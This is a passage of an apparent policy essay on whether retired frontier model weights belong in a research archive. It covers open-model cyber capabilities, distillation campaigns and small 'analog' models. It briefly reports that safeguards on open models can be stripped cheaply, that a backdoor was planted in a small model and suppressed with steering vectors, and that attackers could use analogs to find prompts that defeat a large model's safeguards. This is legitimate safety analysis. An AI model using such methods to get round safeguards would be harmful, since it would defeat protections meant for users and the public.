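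AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 too could build complete cyberattacks on its own.

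Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a known bug in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. An archive that strictly applied the relative rule would still refuse Mythos Preview based on this test, though chance could easily explain a difference of six.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warnings about open models. But the model also ranks near the front in Z.ai's own figures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Closed models still lead overall. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that the top eight models on one widely used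 leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed, and that open models were a few months behind.

Developers usually keep a model in service for longer than public models take to match it in cyber offence. Claude Opus 4.5 will be about fourteen months old when it retires, and GLM-5.2 matched it in AISI's simulated attacks after less than seven. For cyber offence, a relative rule would therefore often let the archive accept a model as soon as it retires. AISI warns against assuming the same about other dangers. If nobody can show that public models have caught up with a model in biology, the archive would have to keep it out, however far behind it had fallen in everything else.

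### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is one way developers catch up. A company sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This copies abilities without copying weights. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described distillation as routine. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often use the technique in research.

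In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, against the developers' terms. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got round regional bans through a grey market of resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies say that Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek drew on GPT-4, among other models.

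Anthropic had made a similar accusation earlier, estimating that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. When the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

If the agencies are right, rivals have already taken much of what they wanted from some retired models, so they have less reason to steal the weights. This applies most to models that were on sale for a year or more, and much less to a model like Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could query.

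Stolen weights would still be worth more than saved answers. Rivals can't collect more answers once a developer switches a model off, but someone with the weights could generate as many as they liked, see the probability of every possible next token and have no account for the developer to close. Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying that distilled models "appear to match" American ones.

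The defences against distillation create a problem for researchers. The three agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A scientist who opens an account to run a large benchmark could look like a copier and unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. An archive that vets its users could give them the model's real answers.

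### Why an old model can stay dangerous

Archived weights don't change, but people may later find ways to build more capable models from them. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training that teaches a model particular skills. In a test of taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%, against 6% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

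An archive that had tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have found no such ability, but further training had produced it by August. A thief with enough skill and computing power might do the same with a stolen model. Removing safeguards is much cheaper, and Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

However, a thief who can improve a stolen model with further training could start from a free one instead. The danger is greatest when a closed model has a stronger base than any public model, even if its test scores are no higher. The archive could check for this by giving the retired model and its open-weight rival the same further training before comparing them. That would be expensive, and it could not account for better training methods developed later. A cheaper precaution is to wait until some months after public models have surpassed the retired model by a wide margin. The wait also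 reduces the expected harm, as a delayed deposit does.

Researchers may also discover a danger that nobody tested for at the time of deposit, as Haggstrom fears, or the threshold may change. Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 (Anthropic 2026). An archive that relied on the earlier thresholds might hold a model that the new ones would exclude.

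The archive's regular reviews should check whether each model still qualifies for admission, as well as whether its security level is right. The deposit agreement should let the archive seal or return a model that no longer qualifies. The archive can do this only while it controls the files, which is another reason to prefer depositing a model to publishing it when it is a close call whether the model falls below the threshold.

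How much harm the matched models do is uncertain. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the direst warnings, but a month is a short time, and a victim often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### What researchers would lose

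Capability thresholds limit safety research most, because outsiders have most reason to check a developer's claims about its most dangerous models, and an absolute rule would keep those models out of the archive. If an archive used the line Anthropic drew in 2025, researchers could study Sonnet 3.7 but not Opus 4, so they could not find out what had changed between the two.

Developers' arrangements for outside review only partly make up for leaving the most capable models out of an archive. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive a fuller copy of the report and publish their opinion of its reasoning. The policy does not require the company to let them rerun the experiments, and it does not provide for later researchers who may have better methods.

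A developer could also use a threshold, like a safety exception to a retention promise, as an excuse to keep an embarrassing model from researchers. An independent tester could reduce this problem, but would need access to the model before the archive decided whether to keep it.

The relative rule hinders research less because most of its refusals should be temporary. The delay still matters if a safety claim about an old model influences decisions about a new one, and somebody has to keep the weights until the archive can admit them. It is therefore better to use a threshold to choose how a model is stored than to justify letting its weights be lost. A model above the threshold could go into a sealed vault or stay with its developer, with a proof of retention and a fixed date for the next review.

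### Small analog models

Another proposal would give researchers a smaller model based on each closed model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require any company that releases a frontier model to publish an "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the original, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3. The company would train the analog on the same data with a similar architecture, and then distil the large model into it.

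Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, about a thousandth of a frontier model's training budget. Training from scratch accounts for $70,053 of this, and the rest pays for distillation, safety training and three years of hosting. The estimate leaves out staff costs, but they think doubling it would cover those too. A developer of the very largest models would pay more, because the proposed minimum size for an analog is above 8 billion weights when the original model has over 1.6 trillion.

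The proposal depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. The best evidence comes from steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oozeer and others planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights and found a vector that suppressed it. Oozeer's team then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The backdoor had worked almost every time in these models, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5% of the time, within two percentage points of the rate with vectors made specially for them.

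In a second study, Lee and others found that models with 1 to 70 billion weights arrange their tokens in very similar patterns. They used this similarity to move seven steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model. Each study cost less than $80 in computing time.

These results are encouraging but cover a narrow range of model sizes. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest model that received a vector in either study. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage, and that frontier models may have behaviours that don't appear in small ones. Those behaviours are often the ones that safety researchers most want to examine. Translating a vector also requires access to the internals of both models, so outsiders could develop a method on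 the analog but would need the developer or an archive to try it on the original.

Upadhyay and colleagues also point to more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models related to Meta's LLaMA to develop safety and interpretability tools. These studies show how much researchers can do with open weights, but they support the case for analogs less directly, because LLaMA was not a small copy of a closed model.

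Analogs also carry some risk. A developer would be publishing a distilled version of its own product while trying to stop rivals from making one. Attackers might use the analog to search for prompts that also defeat the large model's safeguards. The proposed size cap, delay and security check before release are meant to address these concerns. Any theft from an archive would still do more damage than the theft of an analog, which would already be public.

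An analog is a poor substitute for the original in replication studies. It would give different answers, so a scientist could not use it to check whether a published result about GPT-4 was correct. It would be more useful alongside a protected original. Researchers could explore freely on the analog, work out which measurements matter, and then ask the archive to run a few of them on the original. The archive would have fewer programs to approve and less data to check, and the original could stay sealed for most of the year.
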